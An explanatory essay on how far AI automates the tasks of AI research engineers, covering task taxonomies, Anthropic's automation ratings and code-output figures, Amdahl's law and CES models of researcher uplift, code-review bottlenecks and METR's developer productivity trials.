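# Automating the tasks of AI research engineering and automating the job

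## The research engineer's job as a set of tasks

A research engineer at an AI company builds and runs the experiments, code and computing infrastructure behind new AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ people to do this work and also make AI systems that do much of it. By November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that the company merged into its codebase (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that some research staff at leading companies hand all of their coding to AI. The companies still employ research engineers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems but does not yet have one that can design and develop its own successor unaided.

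Much of the puzzle comes from treating task automation and job replacement as the same event. A task is a unit of work with its own input and output, such as monitoring a training run. A job is the set of tasks that one employee holds, together with responsibility for their joint result. *Task automation* happens when AI completes a task with little or no human work. *Job replacement* happens when the employer does without the employee and loses nothing it is unwilling to lose. A company hires a research engineer because it wants a better model, and code is one of several things that have to go right to produce one.

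### One project from start to finish

It is hard to tell from a job title what a research engineer does. Anthropic gives all its technical staff the title "Member of Technical Staff", and engineers are often the first authors of its papers. OpenAI asks applicants for research engineering posts to be skilled with very large distributed computing systems and to contribute to the science behind the algorithms. In *The AI Roles Continuum*, Piskala (2026) draws these details from companies' public job descriptions and concludes that research engineers and research scientists now do overlapping work, with differences that often come down to rank, pay or theoretical training. Research engineers still tend more towards turning ideas into running code, setting up large training runs, maintaining the codebase and building tools for colleagues.

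Suppose a team wants its language model to read long documents using less computation. Such a model relates each word of a text to the others through a calculation called attention, and the computation this takes grows roughly with the square of the text's length. A variant called sparse attention computes only some of the word pairs. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, used the change to sparse attention as a sample task in interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers for the research group Epoch AI. The interviewees' accounts of their own work describe most of the steps in such a project.

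Someone first has to decide to work on the cost of processing long documents, which means reading what others have tried and guessing how much improvement is left to find. This takes little time, but six of the eight interviewees stressed its importance, since a poor choice of topic spoils all the work that follows. The next step is a plan that specifies which size of model to test, what to compare it with, and how large a loss of accuracy the saving would justify. The engineer then writes a first version inside an existing codebase, and it probably doesn't work. One interviewee estimated that a fairly complex method would need five rounds of debugging. Some bugs crash the program, while others let it finish but produce wrong numbers.

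Once the code works, the engineer needs chips to run it on. One person described painstakingly keeping a spreadsheet of training jobs and consulting the manual for the scheduler, the program that allocates a cluster's machines. While the model trains, someone checks the logs, notices when a machine has failed and restarts the run. People who worked on small experiments hardly mentioned any of this to Owen, but those who worked on large ones called it a serious challenge, so people with the same job title may spend their time quite differently.

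Suppose the experiment then shows that the new model costs half as much to run on long documents but scores a point lower on a reading test. The lower score may come from sparse attention itself, a leftover bug or chance, and to find out which, the engineer has to form new hypotheses and run smaller experiments within the original one. An engineer who comes to trust the result must also convince colleagues, because someone has to agree to use a large amount of computing power to put the change into the company's main model. Six interviewees mentioned communication, mostly meaning informal talk within a project. Papers and documentation often came up as an afterthought.

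### Economists' task lists and their limits

Labour economists routinely break jobs into tasks. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane popularised the approach in 2003, when they treated occupations as bundles of tasks and examined how computers had affected each kind. Between 1960 and 1998, American work shifted from routine tasks towards analysis and dealing with people. According to *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), most of that shift happened within occupations. People kept their job titles while their work changed, so counting only titles would have missed most of the shift.

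The usual source for such work is O*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor describes 1,016 occupations through 18,796 tasks. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, reviewed 19 major studies of AI's effect on work and found that most of the research relies heavily on O*NET. But it is close to useless for the research engineer. O*NET OnLine's page for the nearest occupation, *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, lists 15 tasks. One is "Design computers and the software that runs them." Another is about operational budgets, and roughly half concern management or coordination. None covers running an experiment or training a model. The whole sparse-attention project, from the choice of topic to the last argument with colleagues, would fit under the first entry, which is about analysing problems to develop solutions involving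 hardware and software. An economist who rated that entry as 50% automated could not tell from it which parts of the project were automated.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) attempts a better task list for this field. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho compiled more than sixty tasks from the research literature and their own brainstorming, and grouped them by stage of the research cycle. Envisioning's *O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists the six categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Each category has its own inputs and outputs and splits into subcategories, which contain the individual tasks. For "Run", the input is a benchmark with its supporting software, and the output is the final results. Its subcategories are monitoring runs, keeping large hardware clusters healthy, and keeping the service that answers users' requests stable.

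The three researchers also rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far they think current AI automates it. The right-hand column below is an invented example that uses the task of watching a training run.

| Level | Definition | Watching a training run at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing | The engineer reads the logs alone |
| 1, marginal | AI is occasionally convenient, for lookups or polishing text, but the way of working stays the same | The engineer asks AI what an error message means |
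| 2, assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; the person drives and reviews everything | AI writes a script that plots the logs; the engineer studies the plots |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; the person makes the calls and joins the pieces | AI searches the logs for the fault; the engineer picks the remedy and directs each step |
| 4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; the person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks AI to keep the run healthy overnight and approves its changes |
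| 5, autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement | AI watches and repairs the run, and nobody needs to look |

Anthropic has since applied the scale to its own research and development. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or higher, and Claude was fully autonomous in none of the work that Anthropic measured. More than 64% was therefore at exactly level 3, where a person still directs closely and makes the decisions. The share of work counted as automated can be "over 90%", "26%" or "none", depending on which level is the threshold. Task automation in the strict sense requires level 5, which Claude did not reach in any of the measured work. This largely explains why the engineers still have jobs, though the rise in work led by Claude over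 those six months suggests that the explanation may not hold for long.

These are a company's ratings of itself, and Epoch's researchers call their own scoring "quite subjective". A single share for the whole company also hides a lot of variation. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an openly released model for mathematics and web search, nine of the model's main developers each rated 11 categories of their work on a similar five-level scale. Two categories got level 4: experimentation and monitoring, and the engineering needed to deploy the model. Designing the model's architecture and designing its learning algorithm each got level 2, and none of the nine rated either above 3. The other seven categories got level 3. OpenAI also uses Epoch's task list, but it publishes how often its AI agents succeed in each category rather than how much of the work people have handed over.

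### What researchers expected in 2024

The eight people Owen interviewed two years earlier expected a similar gap between operating and designing. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large industrial AI laboratories, two were in open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up. Owen found them through their publications, existing contacts and referrals, so they were informed but not a representative sample of the profession. All eight expected automation over the following five years to centre on implementation, mainly coding and debugging, and expected forming hypotheses and interpreting results to be harder for AI. Owen's summary chart also places monitoring training runs among the easier tasks, and puts detailed planning, performance engineering and organising large distributed runs in an uncertain middle group.

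The participants disagreed about the pace of automation. Two expected that within five years AI agents would implement code and whole experiments from plain-language descriptions. By their own estimates of how they spend their time, this might cover half or more of their work. Four expected steadily better assistants but little full automation. The remaining two expected a modest effect, and one participant named a productivity gain of 20 to 50% as an extremely optimistic upper limit.

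The two optimists were right about coding, with nearly three of their five years still to run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes research staff in 2026 who delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems. The ranking of tasks has been less accurate. Debugging was expected to be one of the easy tasks, but in September 2026 GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days. AI systems now sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work out, though judging ideas was expected to be hard. "Debugging" and "choosing ideas" are probably too broad to be easy or hard as a whole. One of Owen's more sceptical interviewees had already said that fixing a program that runs but gives mathematically wrong results is much harder, and more useful, than fixing one that throws an error.

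The interviewees also differed on how much of the job a given task takes up. In the shorter *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen reports what they said would follow if AI could carry out the sparse-attention change alone. One, who had once spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention, said such an AI would automate 60% of their working time. Another said it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

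### How the cut changes the percentage

A "percentage of tasks automated" therefore depends on choices that have nothing to do with AI, such as whether to weight tasks by hours. In a hypothetical 40-hour week, an engineer spends 2 hours choosing an experiment, 16 writing code, 6 watching the training run, 10 debugging, and 6 interpreting and presenting the results. If AI can do only the coding and the watching unaided, that is 40% of the tasks (two of five) but 55% of the hours (22 of 40).

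Now suppose someone lists the coding as four tasks: the data loader, the change to the model, the tests and the evaluation script. AI's abilities haven't changed, but it now completes five tasks out of eight. If someone else keeps the coding as one task and divides the interpretation into checking the figures, deciding whether the effect is real, deciding what to try next and convincing the team, AI completes two out of eight.

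| Way of cutting the same week | Tasks | Tasks AI completes | Share by count | Share by hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five broad tasks | 5 | 2 | 40% | 55% |
| Coding as four tasks | 8 | 5 | 63% | 55% |
| Interpretation as four tasks | 8 | 2 | 25% | 55% |
| Debugging as three tasks | 7 | 4 | 57% | 70% |

Even when tasks are weighted by hours, splitting them more finely changes the figure whenever AI can do part of a task. The last row splits the 10 hours of debugging into 4 hours of reproducing the error, 4 of finding the cause and 2 of writing the fix. AI could already do the first and last of these, but a list with a single entry for debugging couldn't record that.

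Real estimates shift by about as much. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that AI could substantially speed up 44% of massage therapists' tasks, on a common measure that gives an occupation's core tasks full weight and its supplementary tasks half. Those tasks, such as treatment plans and client records, fill an estimated 16% of the therapists' working hours. When they reweighted all occupations by time, 11 of the 25 that had ranked as most exposed to AI changed. Anthropic's index of how far AI already reaches into each job also weights tasks by time, and it counts a task in full if AI performs it alone and as half if AI assists a person.

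Weighting tasks by hours has a weakness too, because hours measure how long a task takes and ignore its consequences. Choosing the experiment takes up 5% of the invented week, but a bad choice can waste the other 95%. The weights also depend on which week the hours come from. Hours from the week as it was before AI describe a job that no longer exists. If the hours come from the present week, an automated task gets almost no weight because it takes almost no human time, so the engineer's job can look barely automated even when much of it has been automated.

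Epoch AI at least states a rule for dividing the job into tasks. Its researchers split a task whenever its parts would plausibly become automatable at very different times, which solves the debugging problem in the table. They considered organising the list by stages of model development but decided against it, partly because "writing code for experiments" would have appeared several times. They also divided the work more finely where it calls for taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree most about those tasks. This is sensible for tracking AI, but a plain count of the tasks will give judgement more weight than it would have in a list that divided coding finely.

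The length of the tasks also affects how much of a job looks automatable. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two language models rate every O*NET task by how much of it a worker could hand to an AI agent, then weighted the results by employment in 146 countries. By these ratings, workers could hand over at least part of the task in 35.2% of the world's working time, but the whole task in only 2.5%. Full delegation was most common for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. The figures cover farming and bricklaying as well as office work, so they don't apply directly to AI companies. Still, they suggest that if a research project were divided into 12-minute tasks, many would look ready to hand over, but someone would still have to choose the tasks and combine the results.

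### From automated tasks to a replaced employee

Outside the AI companies, too, AI takes over tasks without eliminating the job. In July 2026, Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos asked 1,106 employed American adults whether AI now handles all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. One in five said yes for at least one of ten listed tasks, most often data analysis. Epoch's analysts rightly warn against reading this as displacement. The colleague who used to do the analysis presumably did other things as well, and the survey did not establish what happened to such colleagues.

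The research engineer's responsibility adds to the difficulty. If AI writes the sparse-attention code, watches the run and drafts the summary, the company still has to decide whether to put the change into its main model, and the engineer is accountable for that decision. An employer who removed the engineer would have to give the decision to someone else or trust an AI with it, and counting completed tasks can't settle whether that would be a loss.

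Forecasters care because many of them expect the full automation of AI research to speed up AI progress enormously, as AI systems improve their successors. Someone who reads "over 90%" as nine-tenths of the way there could expect full automation much too early if the remaining tasks delay the rest. They could also expect it too late. Epoch AI's researchers point out that AI systems might never need to do some of the listed tasks, such as writing a memo of key findings for colleagues, if they can share results in other ways. AI systems might even make progress in ways that look nothing like current human research, in which case a list based on human work would miss what matters most.

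## How much faster the job goes when some tasks are automated

In the hypothetical 40-hour week, AI could take over coding and monitoring the training run, which took 22 hours. If it did both instantly, a project that used to take the engineer a week would take the remaining 18 hours, and the engineer would finish about 2.2 times as many projects.

Computer scientists call this arithmetic Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. Let $b$ be the share of working time that goes to the tasks AI helps with, and $g$ the factor by which AI speeds those tasks up. If a project used to take one unit of time, the tasks with AI help now take $b/g$ and the rest still take $1-b$. The whole job therefore goes faster by a factor of

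$$\frac{1}{b/g + 1 - b}$$

Suppose AI makes the tasks that fill 60% of an engineer's time go five times as fast. Those tasks now take 12% of the original time and the other 40% is unchanged, so a project takes 52% as long and the engineer works about 1.9 times as fast. If AI did those tasks instantly, the engineer would work only 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40% would remain.

If AI fully automates the tasks that took 90% of an engineer's time, the job goes at most 10 times as fast, and less than that if the engineer spends any time instructing the AI or checking its work. Automating 95% would raise the limit to 20, and 98% would raise it to 50, so knowing only that AI does "over 90%" of the work isn't enough to tell how large the gain could be. Counting tasks doesn't measure $b$, because $b$ is a share of the hours worked before AI.

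Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same tasks in the same proportions, however fast one of them becomes. But the engineer on the sparse-attention project can change those proportions. When the reading score dropped, the engineer might once have spent a day thinking about which of three explanations was most likely, then coded a test for that one. If AI writes the code, it may be quicker to test all three and think less. In that case, the engineer replaces some judgement with code and saves more time than the law predicts.

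### When code can stand in for other work

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$. At zero, neither can replace the other at all, as with left and right shoes. The higher the number, the closer the two come to butter and margarine. Both comparisons are from Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In July 2026 he applied a standard economic formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, to researchers' work:

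$$Y = \left[\,b\,q_c^{\,\rho} + (1-b)\,q_o^{\,\rho}\,\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

- $Y$ is the researcher's total useful output.
- $q_c$ is the amount of code the researcher produces and $q_o$ the amount of everything else, such as plans, interpretation and communication. Both are multiples of the amount before AI, so both start at 1.
- $b$ is the share of working time that went to coding before AI.
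- $\rho$ carries no new information. It is $\sigma$ in the form that the exponents need.

The researcher has as many hours as before, but an hour of coding now yields $g$ times as much code. This $g$ is the *coding uplift*. If researchers split their hours so as to get the most out of them, code grows by a factor of $g^{\sigma}$ relative to the other work. Their total output grows by the *researcher uplift*:

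$$U = \left[\,b\,g^{\,\sigma-1} + (1-b)\,\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

When $\sigma = 0$, both exponents are −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. When $\sigma = 1$, the formula divides by zero, but its limit as $\sigma$ approaches 1 is $U = g^{b}$, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case.

The table applies the formula to a researcher who used to spend half the week coding and now codes eight times as fast.

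| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Share of time on coding afterwards | Code output | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 11% | 1.78× | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 4.2× | 2.18 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 50% | 8× | 2.83 |
| 2 | 89% | 14.2× | 4.5 |

At an elasticity of 0, extra code is useless without extra planning and interpretation, so the researcher cuts coding to a ninth of the week and spends the freed hours on the other tasks. The tool makes this researcher 1.78 times as productive. At an elasticity of 2, code replaces other work well enough that the researcher does little besides coding, and the same tool makes them 4.5 times as productive.

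The elasticity matters even more for the maximum speedup. If AI fully automates 90% of the working time, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 10 times. At an elasticity of 0.5, where automated and human work are still poor substitutes for each other, the limit is 100 times. At an elasticity of 1 or more, there is no limit. Forecasts of the effect of near-complete automation therefore depend heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured well for AI research, and on whether CES is the right formula, since it doesn't capture work in which one bad step spoils the rest.

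### Anthropic's figures for code

In June 2026 Anthropic published an article with two figures that people have used to estimate the uplift. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025, when Anthropic released the coding agent Claude Code as a research preview. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. The article's introduction gives the baseline as 2021–2025 instead, but output per engineer stayed flat from 2021 through 2024, so choosing a different baseline year within that period hardly changes the comparison.

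Anthropic can trace 80% of its merged lines of code to Claude. The company's leaders had given a figure of 90% or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code. Some of the remaining 20% is auto-generated, so people typed less than a fifth of the merged code by hand.

We can infer little about speed from Claude's 80% share of the code. Total output would be five times higher if engineers wrote as much as before and Claude added four times that amount, but it would be unchanged if Claude wrote four-fifths of what the engineers would have written anyway. In October 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with a 90% share, because AI lets people produce a lot of very low-value code with little effort. A reader objected that developers are still responsible for the quality of what they merge, and said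 a gain of less than fourfold would be surprising.

The eightfold rise in lines of code is more informative, since it measures a change in output. Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Anthropic also says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the code. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

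### From eight times the code to a researcher uplift

Kwa asked what the eightfold rise implies for a researcher's whole output. He wanted an uplift in the serial sense, where a value of 2 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast. (Twice as many researchers would be a different thing, and probably a less useful one.)

He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI, and that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. He also assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, which is roughly the median answer among the people he asked, and that AI doesn't help with the other half, which is deliberately pessimistic.

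In the Cobb-Douglas case, researchers keep coding for half the week, so writing eight times the code means a coding uplift of 8. The researcher uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

For other elasticities, Kwa separates coding uplift, which Anthropic didn't publish, from code output, which it did. Code output, $M$, is the coding uplift multiplied by the change in hours spent coding. In the CES model this works out as

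$$M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

Setting $M$ to 8 and choosing an elasticity fixes both unknowns. These are Kwa's results:

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Coding uplift needed | Share of time on coding now | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column barely changes with the elasticity, although the elasticity made a large difference in the earlier table. That table held the coding uplift at 8 and let code output vary. Here code output is fixed, and two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift time away from coding, so they can only have produced eight times the code if each hour of coding became far more productive. That frees many hours for the rest of the job. If code is a good substitute, researchers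 spend more time coding, and a modest gain per hour accounts for all the extra code. They benefit more from this smaller gain because they can use code in place of other work.

The near-perfect cancellation is a coincidence of the number 8. Kwa shows that a small change in the elasticity, away from 1, changes the logarithm of the uplift by about

$$b(1-b)\left[\frac{(\ln M)^2}{2} - \ln M\right](\sigma - 1)$$

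The bracket is zero when $\ln M = 2$, or $M = e^2 \approx 7.39$. Anthropic's figure happens to be close to this. The estimate stays within 3% of 2.83 for elasticities between 0.5 and 2.

Kwa also argues that the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output rules out a strict bottleneck. At an elasticity of zero, a researcher has no use for more code than their other work can absorb. If that other work used to fill half the week, spending the whole week on it would only double it, so code output could at most double too. Low but non-zero elasticities are arithmetically possible but look odd. Kwa thinks it reasonable to assume that coding uplift is below 23x and that contributors still spend more than 17% of their time coding, which would make the elasticity at least 0.5.

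The estimate depends much more on how much of the job was coding than on the elasticity. Kwa says he is very unsure of the 50% share and keeps it only for simplicity. In the Cobb-Douglas case, eight times the code gives an uplift above 2 only if coding took more than a third of the time. Writing code fills 40% of the invented week, which gives an uplift of 2.3. Counting debugging as coding raises the share to 65% and the uplift to 3.9. The earlier problem of how to divide the job into tasks therefore affects this estimate too.

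Kwa then drops the assumption that AI speeds up all code equally. He divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes work that can't easily replace each other. When AI makes low-stakes coding 8 times as fast, it makes high-stakes coding only twice as fast. If low-stakes work made up between 30% and 90% of coding time before AI, researcher uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66. These results are less stable, and can shift by as much as 17% depending on the assumed elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of code.

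### Reasons to expect less than a doubling

All of this assumes that a line of code written in 2026 is worth as much as one written in 2024, but AI may use more lines for the same function. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers did some tasks with AI and some without, and with AI they wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by the middle estimate of 1.83, which Kwa calls sketchy, reduces it to 4.4. His model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08, so verbosity alone could bring the estimate down to about 2.

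Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the output figures much further. Output per person was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. It rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the baseline over the next two quarters, but his impression is that the newer models were not much wordier than the old ones. He concedes that this argument weakens if researchers become too busy to read and trim the code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a comparison of five coding agents on real projects, found that the median size of Claude Code's proposed changes was about eight times that of the other groups. People may give Claude Code bigger tasks, and the study had no data to separate this from wordiness.

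Another worry is that people now write code they would never have bothered with before. At METR, Kwa has seen colleagues diagram every dependency between a project's tasks, or redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. The CES model partly accounts for this, because extra code becomes less valuable as it piles up. Kwa also estimates a minimum value for such code. Most people at METR get less than a 25-fold speedup on it. Someone who spends an hour on code that would have taken 25 hours by hand, instead of on core work, presumably thinks the result is worth at least as much as an hour of core work. The code is then worth at least 4% of what 25 hours of core coding would have produced.

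Some of the new code is substantial. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But a fix to a service that customers use, or a new feature in Claude Code, may help the company a lot without improving the next model. Kwa notes that if the gains were mostly in jobs outside research, Anthropic's research would have sped up by less than his estimate.

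Poor use of time is a more serious problem for the argument, because it undermines the claim about bottlenecks as well as the size of the estimate. Suppose that code and other work can't replace each other at all, that AI makes coding eight times as fast, and that everyone keeps coding for half the week because it has become fun. Anthropic would merge eight times as much code and do no more research than before. Kwa's model excludes this case only because it assumes that researchers wouldn't waste their time. Someone already confident that coding can't replace judgement could conclude from the same eightfold rise that Anthropic's researchers write too much code.

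Kwa considers two further explanations and rejects both. One is that AI gives huge speedups on a small, unimportant part of coding and almost none elsewhere. He finds this implausible because people at the frontier now write very little code by hand. The other is that the group of people in the average has changed. The eightfold figure is a mean over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so it doesn't describe the median engineer. But if occasional coders have joined that group, they have probably pulled the average down. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports, citing an Anthropic workforce study, that managers at the company now make twice as many code commits and that other non-engineers increasingly write code too.

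Kwa concludes that uplift from coding agents alone is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. If AI also made the other half of the job just 1.3 times as productive, an uplift of 2.83 would rise to 3.22. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has since estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but that is a research speedup, which also depends on computing power.

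Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with him. Nate Rush finds a twofold uplift for a single researcher plausible, but thinks Kwa concludes too much from a single measure. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that around half of it might be nearly worthless, which would leave about 2.5 times as much useful code. Kwa's simplest formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6, so assumptions that are not extreme are enough to overturn his result. Rush also thinks it is unclear which people the average covers.

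Anthropic's next figure supports Rush's caution. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company's stock-market filing puts daily code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 at more than 45 times the 2024 average. With 45 in place of 8, Kwa's formulas give an uplift of 3.7 at an elasticity of 0.5, 6.7 at 1, and 12.2 at 2. The cancellation no longer holds, so the estimate depends heavily on the elasticity. Even the lowest estimate requires engineers to code 550 times as fast and spend 4% of their time coding, which is hard to believe. The two figures may also not measure the same thing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing never defines a code "contribution". If they do, code output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, and it seems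 more likely that a line of code lost much of its value than that researchers became several times more productive in three months.

### Code that waits for a reader

A better test would measure both the code and its results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) come close to this for ordinary software in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers there write code, save it in batches, and submit a *pull request*, a proposed change for others to review. If the reviewers approve, the change enters the project, and eventually the project issues a release.

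IT Brew reports that agents that write code alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, but pull requests by only 65% and releases by only 20%. A 741% rise is 8.4 times as much code, almost exactly Anthropic's figure. Kwa's simplest formula would convert that into an uplift of 2.9, but releases rose by a factor of only 1.2.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to Kwa. Releases may have become larger, and many GitHub projects are hobbies that nobody is in a hurry to finish. But on four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps and no increase in total use, which counts against each release having become much more valuable. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25, well below Kwa's lower limit of 0.5. Both numbers can be right, though, because their elasticity is between AI effort and human effort, while his is between coding and everything else.

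Human review explains part of the loss. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied more than 700 software companies from 2021 to March 2026. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, the companies produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests after they adopted coding agents, but Chen and Stratton found no significant change in how quickly the companies completed planned features and fixes. The share of pull requests for which reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled, and 14% more of the staff took part in reviewing. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average review time rose from about 7 days to 10.5.

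Review work grows with the amount of code, which Amdahl's law leaves out because it treats the work without AI help as fixed. A hypothetical researcher might spend half the week writing code, a tenth reviewing it and the rest on other work. If writing becomes eight times as fast, the whole job goes 1.78 times as fast. If the AI's code also takes three times as long to review, because it is longer or because nobody on the team wrote it, the whole job goes only 1.31 times as fast.

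Anthropic has run into the same limit. In June 2026 it said that human code review had become a new bottleneck as more code moved through the company, and it cited Amdahl's law. Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, said in a talk that month that writing code and tests now rarely slows the team down. O'Reilly reports that verification, code review and security slow it down instead. The workforce study covered by Business Today found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. The waiting isn't necessarily a waste, since an idle agent costs little, but it suggests that faster agents alone would not shorten those sessions much.

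Review can be automated too, and Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change before it enters the codebase. When the company ran this reviewer over old changes, Claude would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service, though that is still a useful addition to human review. Across the companies that Chen and Stratton studied, AI wrote 23.3% of the review comments, so people still did most of the reviewing.

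Companies could also read less of the code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the Claude Code team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase, and one of its pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. So far the damage from agents' code looks smaller than many feared. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found no build-up of maintenance problems on its measures, although developers had to undo some agents' changes much more often than others'. In those projects, people still reviewed the code and probably chose well-defined tasks for the agents, so the result doesn't show how much review a company could safely drop.

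## How much more researchers produce with AI

When someone at an AI company says that AI has made them "four times as productive", they could mean any of three things. They could mean that they write code four times as fast (a *coding uplift* of 4), that they get four times as much useful work done in a week, including planning, reading and meetings as well as code (a *researcher uplift* of 4), or that the company's models now improve four times as fast because of AI (a *research speedup* of 4). These numbers can differ widely even for the same people using the same tool. In the simplest case considered in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026), a coding uplift of 8 produces a researcher uplift of 2.83 and an even smaller research speedup.

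### From a productive researcher to faster progress

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A team that produces twice as many ideas on the same chips has to make some of its experiments wait, or run smaller ones. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt gives a rough rule for how much this matters. Let $L$ be the researcher uplift and $C$ the factor by which the computing power for experiments has grown. Research then goes faster by a factor of

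$$S = L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both labour and computing power doubles the pace. If the company has the same chips as before, $C$ is 1, and a researcher uplift of 2.83 gives a speedup of $2.83^{0.55}$, or about 1.77. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents. He finds 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for computing power somewhat plausible, and also the reverse, so the speedup could be between 1.37 and 2.07. He trusts the rule only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

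The 1.77 times speedup applies to the search for better algorithms. Companies also improve their models by training them with more computing power, and Greenblatt credits this with about a third of AI progress. He assumes that more productive researchers don't speed up that third, so overall progress speeds up by ⅔ × 1.77 + ⅓, or about 1.5 times. Someone could therefore truthfully say that the same tool makes Anthropic 8, 2.8, 1.8 or 1.5 times as fast.

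Estimates of researcher uplift also depend on how people imagine working without AI. Greenblatt, like Kwa, asks how much faster staff would have to do everything to make up for losing AI. An easier question is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, but the answer tends to be larger, because that work probably included tasks nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

All of these quantities compare people who have AI with people who don't. Judging whether AI can replace a research engineer requires a comparison in which the AI works unsupervised, which most of the evidence below doesn't include.

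### Timing developers with and without AI

The most direct way to measure uplift is to time people on real work and randomize when they can use AI. METR did this between February and June 2025 with 16 developers who had contributed for years to large open-source projects. Each developer listed tasks they needed to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Most developers chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

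The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, according to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

The slowdown involved models from early 2025, which developers mostly used as assistants inside an editor. Today's agents work on their own for hours, so the finding is out of date. But the developers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of how much AI helps them.

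METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with this second trial. The measured effect was the reverse of the first trial's. Across more than 800 tasks, the original developers took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, since the confidence intervals run from 38% less to 9% more for the original developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits.

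The researchers don't trust these figures to measure the real effect, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of developers said they kept certain tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

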